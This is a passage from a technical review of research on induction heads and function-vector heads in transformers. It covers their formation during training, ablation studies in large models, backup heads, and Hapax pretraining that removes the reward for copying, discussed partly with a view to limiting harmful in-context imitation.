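The study used two-layer attention-only transformers and a simple task. The model saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then had to label a third image that matched one of the first two. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them didn't help. For a long time the model guessed between the two labels in the prompt and was right half the time. Then induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

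The clamping experiments divided the induction circuit into three parts that form separately: the previous-token head in the first layer, the induction head's matching, and its copying. Fixing only where the previous-token head attends made little difference. When the researchers fixed everything that head does, the phase change still happened but was much sharper, taking about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they fixed both the previous-token and matching parts, leaving the model only copying to learn, the loss fell smoothly instead of dropping suddenly.

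Several gradual processes can produce a sudden change when the progress of each depends on the others. Suppose success depends on the product of three numbers, a × b × c, which should equal 1, and the loss is half the squared error. Gradient descent then increases a at a rate proportional to b × c × (1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this expression is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or about 90 times as much. Each part improves slowly while the others are poor, and all of them speed up together as they improve. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with vectors in place of single numbers.

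The three parts also respond to different features of the data. Having more kinds of character to tell apart delayed the learning of matching but not copying, while having more possible labels delayed copying but not matching. In principle, a developer could therefore slow the learning of copying without making it harder for the model to find the relevant example, although this experiment did not involve harmful content.

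The trained network also had more induction heads than it needed. All eight second-layer heads showed some induction. Accuracy was about 98% both with only the strongest head active and with only that head disabled. Disabling any other single head had almost no effect. In separate runs with just one second-layer head active throughout training, each of the eight could learn the task, though more slowly. The network also had three previous-token heads, which did not pair neatly with particular induction heads.

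Singh and colleagues therefore warned against relying only on ablations that remove heads. Redundancy would make the effects of such ablations look smaller, so the warning doesn't cast doubt on the large effects found in small attention-only models.

### A minimal case with a proof

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, simplified the problem until they could prove how training proceeds. Their model reads N item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of adding it, so different kinds of information never mix.

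If each item is a vector of length D, the model has 28D² weights, or about 115,000 when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move these weights in only 19 independent directions, whatever the size of the model or the task. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. Rotating all the items therefore leaves both the data and the average update unchanged, and only a few simple patterns of weights meet that condition. After ordinary training on random samples, the weights closely fitted the predicted pattern.

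Only three of the 19 numbers became large. They control the previous-token step, the matching and the output, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the head formed in much the same way and slightly sooner. Unlike the limit of 19, which is a theorem, the finding that three are enough is experimental.

They then proved how long the three parts take to form, assuming that nothing else can change. The output forms first, in time proportional to N, the number of pairs in the context. Before the model has learned where to attend, its attention layers return an average of everything in the context. The correct label is a small part of that average, roughly in proportion to 1/N, so passing it on helps a little. Matching forms next, in time proportional to N². Its signal is weaker because it depends on both the second layer's average and an equally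 diluted record of the preceding item from the first layer. Once matching works, the previous-token step follows quickly. With long contexts, doubling the number of pairs makes the whole head take about four times as long to form.

### Timing in language models

Experiments on real text seem to contradict this. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates. They trained many small models with different settings and fitted a formula for the number of updates before the heads appear:

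updates ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences in each update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the sequence length reduces this to about 1,800 updates, but each update contains twice as many tokens, so the total rises to 60 million.

The two results reflect different effects of context length. In the minimal task, the model makes one scored prediction per sequence, so extra pairs only make the right one harder to find. In ordinary language training, the model predicts every token, so a longer sequence provides more to learn from in each update and contains more repeated phrases. Aoyama and colleagues suggested that these benefits outweighed the added difficulty of the search in their experiments.

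Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference to when induction heads appeared. For Pythia, which was trained with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, a little before the steepest rise in its token-loss difference. The range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the 2022 experiments therefore probably results from how those models were trained and is not a fixed point in transformer training.

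Induction heads also form only if induction helps predict the training text. None formed when sequences were 16 tokens or shorter. Aoyama and colleagues also trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how reliably the same token followed it. Reliability mattered more. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens reappeared.

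Developers can intervene in the formation of induction heads. Şahin and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers sped up, delayed or prevented it in a 3-million-parameter language model by changing how much weight chosen tokens received during training. A brief intervention may not be enough to stop the heads from forming. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the training examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, not concentrated around the phase change. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step window during which the heads were emerging.

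The set of heads that act as induction heads can also change during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked every head in three language models with about a billion active parameters each. Induction heads formed early in all three, but of all the heads in the first or final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest early heads initially attended to the induction target more than 150 times as much as to a typical position. By the end of training, that ratio was 3 or less. In another, OLMo, no heads dropped out, and the sets differed only because more heads became induction heads later.

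Some former induction heads became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token, and disabling them no longer mattered. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token. These no longer passed the test for induction heads, but Xu found that the model's induction still depended on them. Anyone choosing heads to remove would therefore have to examine the finished model, and could miss some that matter by looking only at attention patterns.

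### When in-context learning fades

In some small models, in-context learning itself disappears during training. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight labelled images followed by a final image to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the final image. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either read the label from the prompt or remember it from training.

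To test whether the model was using the context or its memory, the researchers gave the classes new labels, 0 or 1, chosen at random for each prompt. Memorized labels were therefore useless, and guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy rose well above 50% and then declined as training continued, even though the training loss was still falling. Stephanie Chan and co-workers had earlier seen no such decline with the same settings, but they had stopped after 500,000 steps, while most of the new runs lasted 50 million.

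Fading therefore requires long training and a task that the model can also solve from memory. It was slower when there were more classes to memorise, and came much later when some classes were moderately more common than others. Deeper models were not consistently better at keeping the ability. A mild penalty on large weights seemed to prevent fading throughout the training runs, but those models remembered few or none of the labels. Too strong a penalty brought fading back.

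Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in two-layer attention-only models and worked out what replaced the ability. Suppose one character has always had the label 24 in training and another the label 25, and a prompt swaps them. Early in training, the model gives the labels shown in the prompt, but later it gives the ones it learned in training, and its accuracy on swapped prompts falls to zero.

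The later model can still copy a label from the prompt, but it has lost the ability to learn a new pairing between an image and a label. If the remembered label appears in the prompt, even beside the wrong image, the model copies it. If the label is missing, the model does barely better than chance.

During this change, the induction circuit's second-layer heads, which copy the label, stay nearly the same, while its first-layer heads switch from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. To test this, the researchers put the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier snapshots. Except in the period before induction heads first formed, the models behaved as they had originally, including the rise and fall of in-context learning, so the decline came from the first layer.

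Learning either strategy also helps the model learn the other. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels in every sequence, so that only the prompt could give the answer, the model learned very slowly. It learned quickly once they gave it the second-layer weights from a fully trained model, even though that model had already lost the ability to learn in context. They concluded that in-context learning appears first because it shares these weights with the slower strategy that eventually replaces it.

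Whether in-context learning persists depends on the data. In the original task, the matching image in the prompt was a different drawing of the same character. When the researchers made it identical to the query image, in-context learning persisted. With the same change, in-context learning in 12-layer models with MLPs showed no sign of decline for as long as the researchers trained them.

A model that has lost the ability in this way resists false labels in its prompt, which is part of the goal of separation. But it also ignores correct labels that are new to it, so it has lost both the useful and the harmful form.

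In-context learning can fade even in a model without induction heads. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found this in a one-layer transformer that never formed any. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a simplified model, which chooses between a predictor based on memory and one based on the prompt, to derive conditions on the training data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. A full transformer behaved similarly on the same kind of data.

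*Dual Process Learning* (2024) offers some evidence from language models as well, using MultiBERTs, a family of models that fill in missing words. Early in training, these models could use context to work out the part of speech of random tokens, but they later lost much of this ability and relied more on what they had learned about individual words.

It is less certain whether large language models lose the ability to learn new pairings. Singh and colleagues did not include any in their 2023 experiments, and they suggested that the large number of rare words in natural language may delay the decline. In the 2022 experiments, the token-loss difference stayed constant to the end of training, but the models could still have lost this ability, because a model could keep copying repeated phrases while no longer using new labels.

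## Knocking out heads in larger models

Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for the role of induction heads in large models, but other researchers have since run ablations on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Two of these studies found different effects on few-shot accuracy. In one, disabling 1% of a model's heads removed much of the benefit of demonstrations. In the other, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

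### Disabling 1% of the heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ranked the heads of two models by prefix-matching score and disabled the top 1% or 3%. This meant about 10 or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 or 69 of the 2,304 in InternLM2-20B. They disabled each head by replacing its output with its average over ordinary English text. For comparison, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

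Some tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In one, the model labels strings of four letters "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. Without demonstrations, the models could only guess, and were right about half the time. With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B got 91.3% right. Disabling the top 1% of heads cut this to 59.7%, and disabling the top 3% cut it to 51.5%. Disabling random heads instead cut it to 85.9% and 79.7%. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less, from 88.1% to 73.4% with the top 1% disabled.

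Another task required the model to match categories rather than exact words. It had to tell pairs like "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) from pairs like "couch soldier" (a piece of furniture and a profession). The researchers left out demonstrations that were too similar to the question, such as "mango monkey" when the question was "mango shark". With ten demonstrations, Llama-3-8B scored 99.4% with all its heads, 96.2% without its ten strongest induction heads (the top 1%) and 69.4% without its thirty strongest (the top 3%).

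On ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of demonstrations as accuracy with ten demonstrations minus accuracy with none. When Llama-3-8B classified sentences as subjective or objective, disabling the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, disabling the top 1% removed more than the whole benefit, so the model did worse with demonstrations than without them. On hate-speech detection, however, disabling induction heads was not much worse than disabling random ones.

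Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, in which they left each head in place but stopped it from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. On the alternating letters, doing this to the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B cut accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were disabled completely. In InternLM2-20B, it hurt performance more than disabling them did. They concluded that these heads mainly do induction.

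However, the blocked tokens include the demonstrations' labels, because the model answers after a colon and the labels are the tokens that followed earlier colons. Any head that reads the labels therefore loses access to them, whether it copies a label or uses the labels to work out the task.

In all these tasks, the answer was also one of a few labels that the demonstrations had already shown, so a model can do quite well by copying, as with the film reviews discussed earlier. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledged that prefix matching is only a proxy for induction and that other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

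### Finding function vectors

Function-vector heads are the main alternative to induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning. A function vector is an internal vector that encodes the demonstrated task and can make the model do it without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this task information.

Suppose the task is naming capitals. The researchers run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task, record one head's output at the last token, just before the model answers, and average these outputs. Because the prompts contain different countries, averaging removes most of the information about any particular country but keeps information about the task.

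Next, they shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The model can no longer rely on the examples to work out the task. The researchers run it on this prompt twice, once normally and once with the head's output replaced by its average from the correct prompts. If the replacement makes "Cairo" more likely, the head's average output carries useful information about the task. The head's score on this prompt is

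S(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, a is the head's output and ā is its average output for the task. f(…)[y] is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, y. If "Cairo" has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.16 when ā replaces a, the score is 0.06. The function-vector heads are those with the highest average scores over many prompts and tasks.

The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used 10 of the model's 448 heads. They gave the model prompts that contained only a new input and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On the questions described earlier, which GPT-J could answer after ten demonstrations, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. The same method raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8% in a 70-billion-parameter version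 of Llama 2.

The choice of heads mattered, because adding the average of GPT-J's whole residual stream at one layer gave an accuracy of only 9.5%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the antonym vector, GPT-J completed sentences of the form 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55.2% of the time, compared with 1.5% without it.

Adding a function vector in the last layers has much less effect, which suggests that later computations have to turn it into an answer. Unlike an induction head, a function vector can lead the model to output "Cairo" when no demonstration mentions that word.

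Function-vector heads can still look like induction heads. They attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, as an induction head would, and some, but not all, also behave like induction heads on other text with repeated tokens. This overlap makes it harder to tell, by disabling heads, which function matters.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven versions of Pythia, four of GPT-2 and one of Llama 2. They scored every head for induction, using 50 random tokens repeated once, and for function vectors, using prompts with ten demonstrations from 26 tasks. They then measured the effects of ablation on 19 other tasks, so they never tested a head on the tasks they had used to choose it.

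They counted the top 2% of heads on the induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% on the function-vector score as function-vector heads. In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, that is about 20 of the 1,024 heads for each type. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups. In the other five, 5 to 15% of the induction heads (one to three in a group of 20) were also function-vector heads.

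But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. This makes a plain ablation misleading. Disabling the 10% of heads in Pythia 6.9B with the highest induction scores, or about 102 heads, would also disable a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction. If few-shot accuracy then fell, the cause could be the loss of that head's function-vector role.

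The plain ablations were consistent with this explanation. Disabling the top induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads, but less than disabling the top function-vector heads. As Yin and Steinhardt disabled more heads, the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads became more similar, but the two sets also overlapped more.

They therefore repeated the experiment with what they called exclusion. To disable 50 induction heads, for example, they chose the 50 heads that ranked highest for induction after excluding any in the top 2% for function vectors. They chose function-vector heads in the same way, excluding the top 2% for induction.

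In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as disabling random heads, when the top function-vector heads were left intact. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy greatly, even when the top induction heads were left intact. The two effects were similar in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters, and the gap between them grew with model size. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros or with the outputs of other heads did not change the conclusion.

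For token-loss difference, by contrast, disabling induction heads had a larger effect than disabling function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although this gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, disabling either group had little more effect than disabling random heads.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast in three other models: an ordinary transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. In all three, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads, while token-loss difference depended more on induction heads. Disabling many induction heads did more damage in the other two models than in the ordinary transformer, so the importance of these heads also depends on a model's architecture and training.

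Yin and Steinhardt argued that earlier work had credited induction heads with in-context learning mainly because of the measure it used. That can explain their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who used token-loss difference, but not their disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who measured few-shot accuracy. To explain the latter, Yin and Steinhardt pointed to the relationship between each head's two scores, which Crosbie and Shutova had not controlled for.

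This explanation may be incomplete. Crosbie and Shutova found a large effect after disabling only about ten heads in Llama-3-8B. If the two groups overlapped as little in that model as in the 12 others, only one or two of those heads would have been top function-vector heads. Losing one or two could matter a great deal, but the difference in tasks is another plausible explanation. Yin and Steinhardt classed 32 of the 45 tasks they drew on as abstractive, including translation and naming capitals. Running both sets of tasks on the same model, with exclusion, would help show which explanation is right.

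Ablation is also limited because it removes everything a head does. Yin and Steinhardt showed which heads few-shot accuracy depends on, but some of those heads also do induction, so the result does not rule out induction as part of why function-vector heads are useful.

### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also tracked the heads across eight training snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens) and kept strengthening until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and continued to improve gradually.

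Many function-vector heads started as induction heads. Early on, they scored about as high for induction as the heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction.

They considered it established that induction heads and function-vector heads are distinct but have related scores, that few-shot accuracy depends more on function-vector heads, and that some function-vector heads develop from induction heads. They labelled as speculation the ideas that function-vector heads carry out more complex or abstract computations and that induction helps a model learn function vectors.

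Their preferred explanation of the change was that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads and get replaced because function-vector heads work better. But this does not explain the function-vector heads that never scored high for induction. They also considered that a function-vector head might combine induction with another mechanism, and that its induction score falls as it attends to more varied things. That explanation fits poorly with the ablations, in which removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage.

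A more direct test would be to keep induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin and colleagues come close to this with a training method that removes the reward for predicting repeated pairs.

### Tasks that do depend on induction heads

Induction heads can be essential even in pretrained language models when the task is to continue a pattern already in the prompt. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with random tokens in three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

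In the simpler version of the main task, each 256-token sequence consisted of shuffled blocks. Every block contained the same eight random tokens in one of four orders, and each order appeared eight times. The same token can therefore have different successors in different blocks. With three tokens, for example, c is followed by a in the block "b c a" but by b in the block "c b a". To predict the next token, a model has to find an earlier occurrence of the current token in a block with the same order. In a harder version, the blocks themselves also came in repeating orders.

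All three models learned to predict these sequences from context. The researchers then set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero. The two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little effect.

Some of the induction heads, mainly in later layers, learned over the course of the prompt which earlier occurrences to attend to. They relied on other heads for information about the surrounding tokens. When the researchers disabled one head that attended to the previous token in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it could barely distinguish the right kind of block from the wrong ones.

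This doesn't contradict Yin and Steinhardt's result, because the answer is always a token that followed the current one earlier in the prompt. The researchers said they had not tested whether the same heads could learn abstract relationships. They also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, which can cause extra damage. But disabling random heads had only a small effect, which suggests that the zeros were not the main reason for the collapse.

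However, random heads are not always a neutral comparison. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) disabled up to 300 heads in several models and measured the probability of the token that came next in an earlier copy of the text. Disabling random heads often increased this probability, and the effect varied between models. Comparing induction heads with a single random set could therefore make them look more or less important than they are.

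### Backup heads

Even for pure copying, the heads with the highest induction scores may be only part of the mechanism. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) looked for the rest by using a model's weights to work out which heads can pass information to each other.

Each head writes to some directions of the residual stream and reads from others. The strength of a connection depends on how well one head's output directions line up with a later head's input directions. If W is the matrix with which the earlier head writes and R is the matrix with which the later one reads, the strength is

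C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The double bars denote the size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. C is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes, and 1 if the earlier head writes in only one direction and the later head reads from only that direction. Elhage and colleagues had used this score to compare particular pairs of heads. Wang calculated it for every pair and used a standard algorithm to sort the heads into strongly connected groups.

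In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 144 heads, one group of 30 contained all five of the heads that scored highest for induction. Wang tested this group on a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. The intact model's copying gain was about 12.4 because its predictions were very poor in the first block and nearly perfect in the second.

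Disabling the five induction heads removed 60.8% of the gain, and disabling the whole group removed 94.7%. Disabling random sets of 30 heads typically removed about 2%. So a search for individual induction heads had missed much of what copying depends on.

Disabling the group's other 25 heads, with the five induction heads intact, removed 72.9% of the gain. Added to the 60.8% for the five, that makes 133.7%, so the percentages can't be separate shares of the gain. The two sets partly depend on each other, because an induction head is of little use if it doesn't receive the information it needs.

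The 25 other heads include the previous-token head with the strongest connections to all five induction heads. Disabling this head alone removed only 1.9% of the gain, and disabling the other 24 alone removed 13.5%. Disabling all 25 removed 72.9%, far more than the sum. Each part could apparently compensate for most of the loss of the other, so testing only the previous-token head would wrongly suggest that copying hardly depends on it.

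The pattern was more extreme in some larger models. The last column of the table gives the typical loss for random sets of heads from outside the group, each as large as the whole group.

| Model | Heads in the group | Gain lost without the top five induction heads | Gain lost without the whole group | Gain lost without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
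| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

A loss of more than 100% means that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In the two largest models, the group contained only four of the top five heads.

Larger models probably have more than five heads that do induction, so disabling only five leaves many of them working. The small effects in GPT-2 medium and large therefore do not necessarily mean that unrelated heads took over. Disabling the largest groups is also less informative. In Pythia 2.8B, the group contained 43% of the model's heads, so disabling it reveals little about which heads are needed for copying.

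Backup heads might also explain part of Yin and Steinhardt's null result. The exclusion left about 20 heads intact in their largest models, and those heads tended to have fairly high induction scores, so they could have done some induction after the others were disabled. But disabling induction heads did affect token-loss difference in these models, which suggests that copying got worse while few-shot accuracy held up.

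### What this means for removing harmful imitation

In GPT-2 medium, disabling the five heads with the highest induction scores left more than 95% of the gain from copying random text. If models copy harmful text in the same way, disabling a few top-scoring heads would do very little to stop them from copying harmful demonstrations. Testing candidate heads one at a time and keeping every head whose removal has no effect would also be a mistake, because other heads may compensate for the one removed.

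Disabling a larger group is more likely to stop the copying, but it also does more damage elsewhere. In GPT-2 small, disabling the five induction heads raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.09, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell by about 9%. Disabling all 30 heads in the group raised the loss by 0.51, which means that probability fell by about 40%.

Richard Wang also tried removing information from the residual stream instead of disabling heads. Deleting two directions at every layer removed 82 to 96% of the copying gain in six models, so backup heads did little to preserve copying. But in Pythia 6.9B, it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.6, making the correct token thousands of times less likely on average. Because of this damage, the method would not be usable for separating harmful copying from anything else.

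Disabling even a few heads can have unpredictable effects. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on letter-pattern tasks like Crosbie and Shutova's. On strings that contained a pattern, disabling one induction head had almost no effect, and disabling three improved performance. The improvement faded as the researchers disabled more, and they reported that disabling induction heads easily broke the model. The improvement is also ambiguous, because a model that favoured "Foo", the correct label for these strings, on every string would show it too.

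Function-vector heads raise a different problem, because some of them work against the correct answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and asked for the label of a fifth pair. Under one rule, the label was A if the two numbers added up to more than 7.

Some of the heads that were sensitive to the labels supported the correct answer, while others suppressed it. Disabling the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across two families of rules. The models were not good at the task to begin with. Even though there were only two possible answers, the largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%.

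In that case, disabling the supporting heads made the correct label less likely relative to the wrong one, and disabling the suppressing heads made it more likely. Disabling both groups left the labels' relative likelihood almost unchanged on average. A null result can therefore occur because two large effects cancel out, as well as because a backup takes over.

One group of heads suppressed correct answers to the number problems but supported correct answers when the task was to give antonyms. Heads that appear to produce bad answers on one task may be useful on another, so developers would need to check a wide range of tasks before removing them.

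Yin and Steinhardt found that models above a billion parameters can lose many induction heads without losing much more few-shot accuracy than they would from losing random heads, which is encouraging for separating useful in-context learning from harmful forms. If harmful imitation depended mainly on induction heads, disabling them could reduce it while leaving most useful learning from demonstrations intact, though work with long documents would probably suffer. But a harmful demonstration can also show a task, such as giving the wrong capital for every country. A new wrong answer need not appear in the prompt, so a model might need function-vector heads to produce it, and disabling those would also damage its ability to learn useful tasks.

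## Pretraining a model without rewarding it for copying

An ablation shows what a finished model uses, but not what it needed to develop. Yin and Steinhardt saw that many function-vector heads performed induction early in training. That stage may have been necessary for those heads to form, or the two abilities may have developed side by side and shared some heads for a while. Disabling heads at the end of training could give the same result in either case. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to train a model that never becomes good at copying and see what else it learns.

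Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model without rewarding it for copying. They described the work in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, which they later revised and retitled *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They called the method Hapax, after *hapax legomenon*, a linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

### Which tokens the loss leaves out

Hapax leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have already occurred together, in that order, in the same stretch of text. The positions it leaves out are

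M = { j : (x_(i−1), x_i) = (x_(j−1), x_j) for some i < j }

where x_j is the token at position j. The training loss is the average of −log p(x_j | earlier tokens) over the remaining positions.

In the text "Anna Bell called. Later Anna Bell left.", with each word and full stop as one token, the loss excludes only the second "Bell", because "Anna Bell" has occurred before. It includes the second "Anna" because "Later Anna" has not occurred before, and "left" because "called" followed "Bell" the first time. The model still reads the second "Bell" and can use it to predict later words, but training never rewards the model for predicting that token.

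An induction head would wrongly predict "called" after the second "Bell". Simple one-token induction is wrong for every token that stays in the loss, because the rule removes any token that followed the same predecessor earlier. The model can therefore lower its loss by making earlier continuations less likely. So Hapax removes the reward for copying and also gives the model a reason to avoid it.

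The trained heads are consistent with this. In the Hapax model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the token they should have copied less likely, compared with only two of the top ten in the ordinary model.

### The models and the controls

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, on 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. They used the same settings as the Pythia models. Hapax left out 13.2 billion of the tokens, or 31.7%.

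Exact matching misses near-copies, such as "National" with and without a leading space. A stricter variant therefore also left out pairs in which both tokens resembled those in an earlier pair. The researchers measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tokens' vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The two versions of "National" score 0.84, but the researchers set the threshold at only 0.3. This threshold removed 52.5% of the tokens, including many that had nothing to do with copying, so they treated the variant as a stress test.

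Training on a third fewer tokens might hurt a model whichever tokens are missing, so the researchers trained another model with 31.7% of positions left out at random. After 5,000 steps, its loss on held-out text was 2.70, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for Hapax. Hapax's higher loss therefore comes almost entirely from which tokens were left out. But the random-masking run covered only a quarter of the full training, and the researchers reported no few-shot scores for it, so it can't show how much the missing tokens affected the model's ability to learn tasks from demonstrations.

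They also trained a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, one ordinary and one Hapax, on 52.4 billion tokens.

### Why they did not target the heads directly

Before settling on this method, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress the attention pattern of induction heads by adding a penalty to the loss for high prefix-matching scores. When they calculated the penalty on random repeated text, the model learned to avoid the pattern there but kept copying in natural language. When they calculated it on the training text itself, prefix-matching scores fell everywhere, but the model could still copy because its heads had learned to get the information from a neighbouring position.

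They also tried resetting any head whose prefix-matching score rose above 0.3. In a 160-million-parameter model, this produced three times as many induction heads as ordinary training. When they also reset the optimiser's record of past updates for those heads, training got stuck.

The model learned some way to copy as long as copying helped it predict the training text. Penalising one attention pattern may therefore fail to remove harmful imitation, since the pattern can disappear while the behaviour remains.

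### Copying without the phase change

To measure copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens, repeated the first 24 and tested whether it predicted the 25th. Accuracy was 66% lower for the Hapax model than for the ordinary one, and 89% lower for the stricter variant.

The phase change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, with scores rising suddenly early in training and then declining. In the Hapax model, only one head ever passed 0.8, and prefix matching developed gradually over about 1,800 steps.

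Other experiments support the link between repeated pairs and induction heads. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) estimated how strongly each training token affected each head of a 3-million-parameter model with two attention layers. The tokens most closely tied to induction were largely the later parts of repeated phrases. Wang and Murfet then retrained the model with different weights on these tokens in the loss. A weight of zero almost entirely prevented induction heads in all four runs. Models with the normal weight usually formed one induction head, while those with four times the weight often formed three, and formed them sooner.

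Aoyama and colleagues changed the text instead of the loss. They selected natural English passages so that only 30% contained a repeated pair, and no induction heads formed.

Some prefix matching survived in the Hapax model, perhaps because previous-token heads also help with other things, such as joining the pieces of a split word. To test this, Şahin and colleagues took the output of an early layer with a strong previous-token head from a partly trained ordinary model and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five at the end of ordinary training. Some heads seem to have a bias towards induction before training, which appears once they receive information about the previous token.

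### Learning tasks without copying

The researchers then tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five demonstrations in each prompt. They repeated the tests using demonstrations that did not contain the answer to the question. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for the billion-parameter models.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out | Hapax, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
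| Letter rules, such as capitalising a word (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as plurals (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translating single words into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering questions about passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

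With the usual demonstrations, Hapax's average score was only slightly lower than the ordinary model's, and the three passage tasks caused the gap. On the other 31 tasks, Hapax averaged about 20.4% and the ordinary model about 18.8%. Hapax did better on 13 of the 22 tasks with a statistically significant difference. It named 42.3% of capitals correctly, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and formed 78.2% of past tenses correctly, compared with 55.3%.

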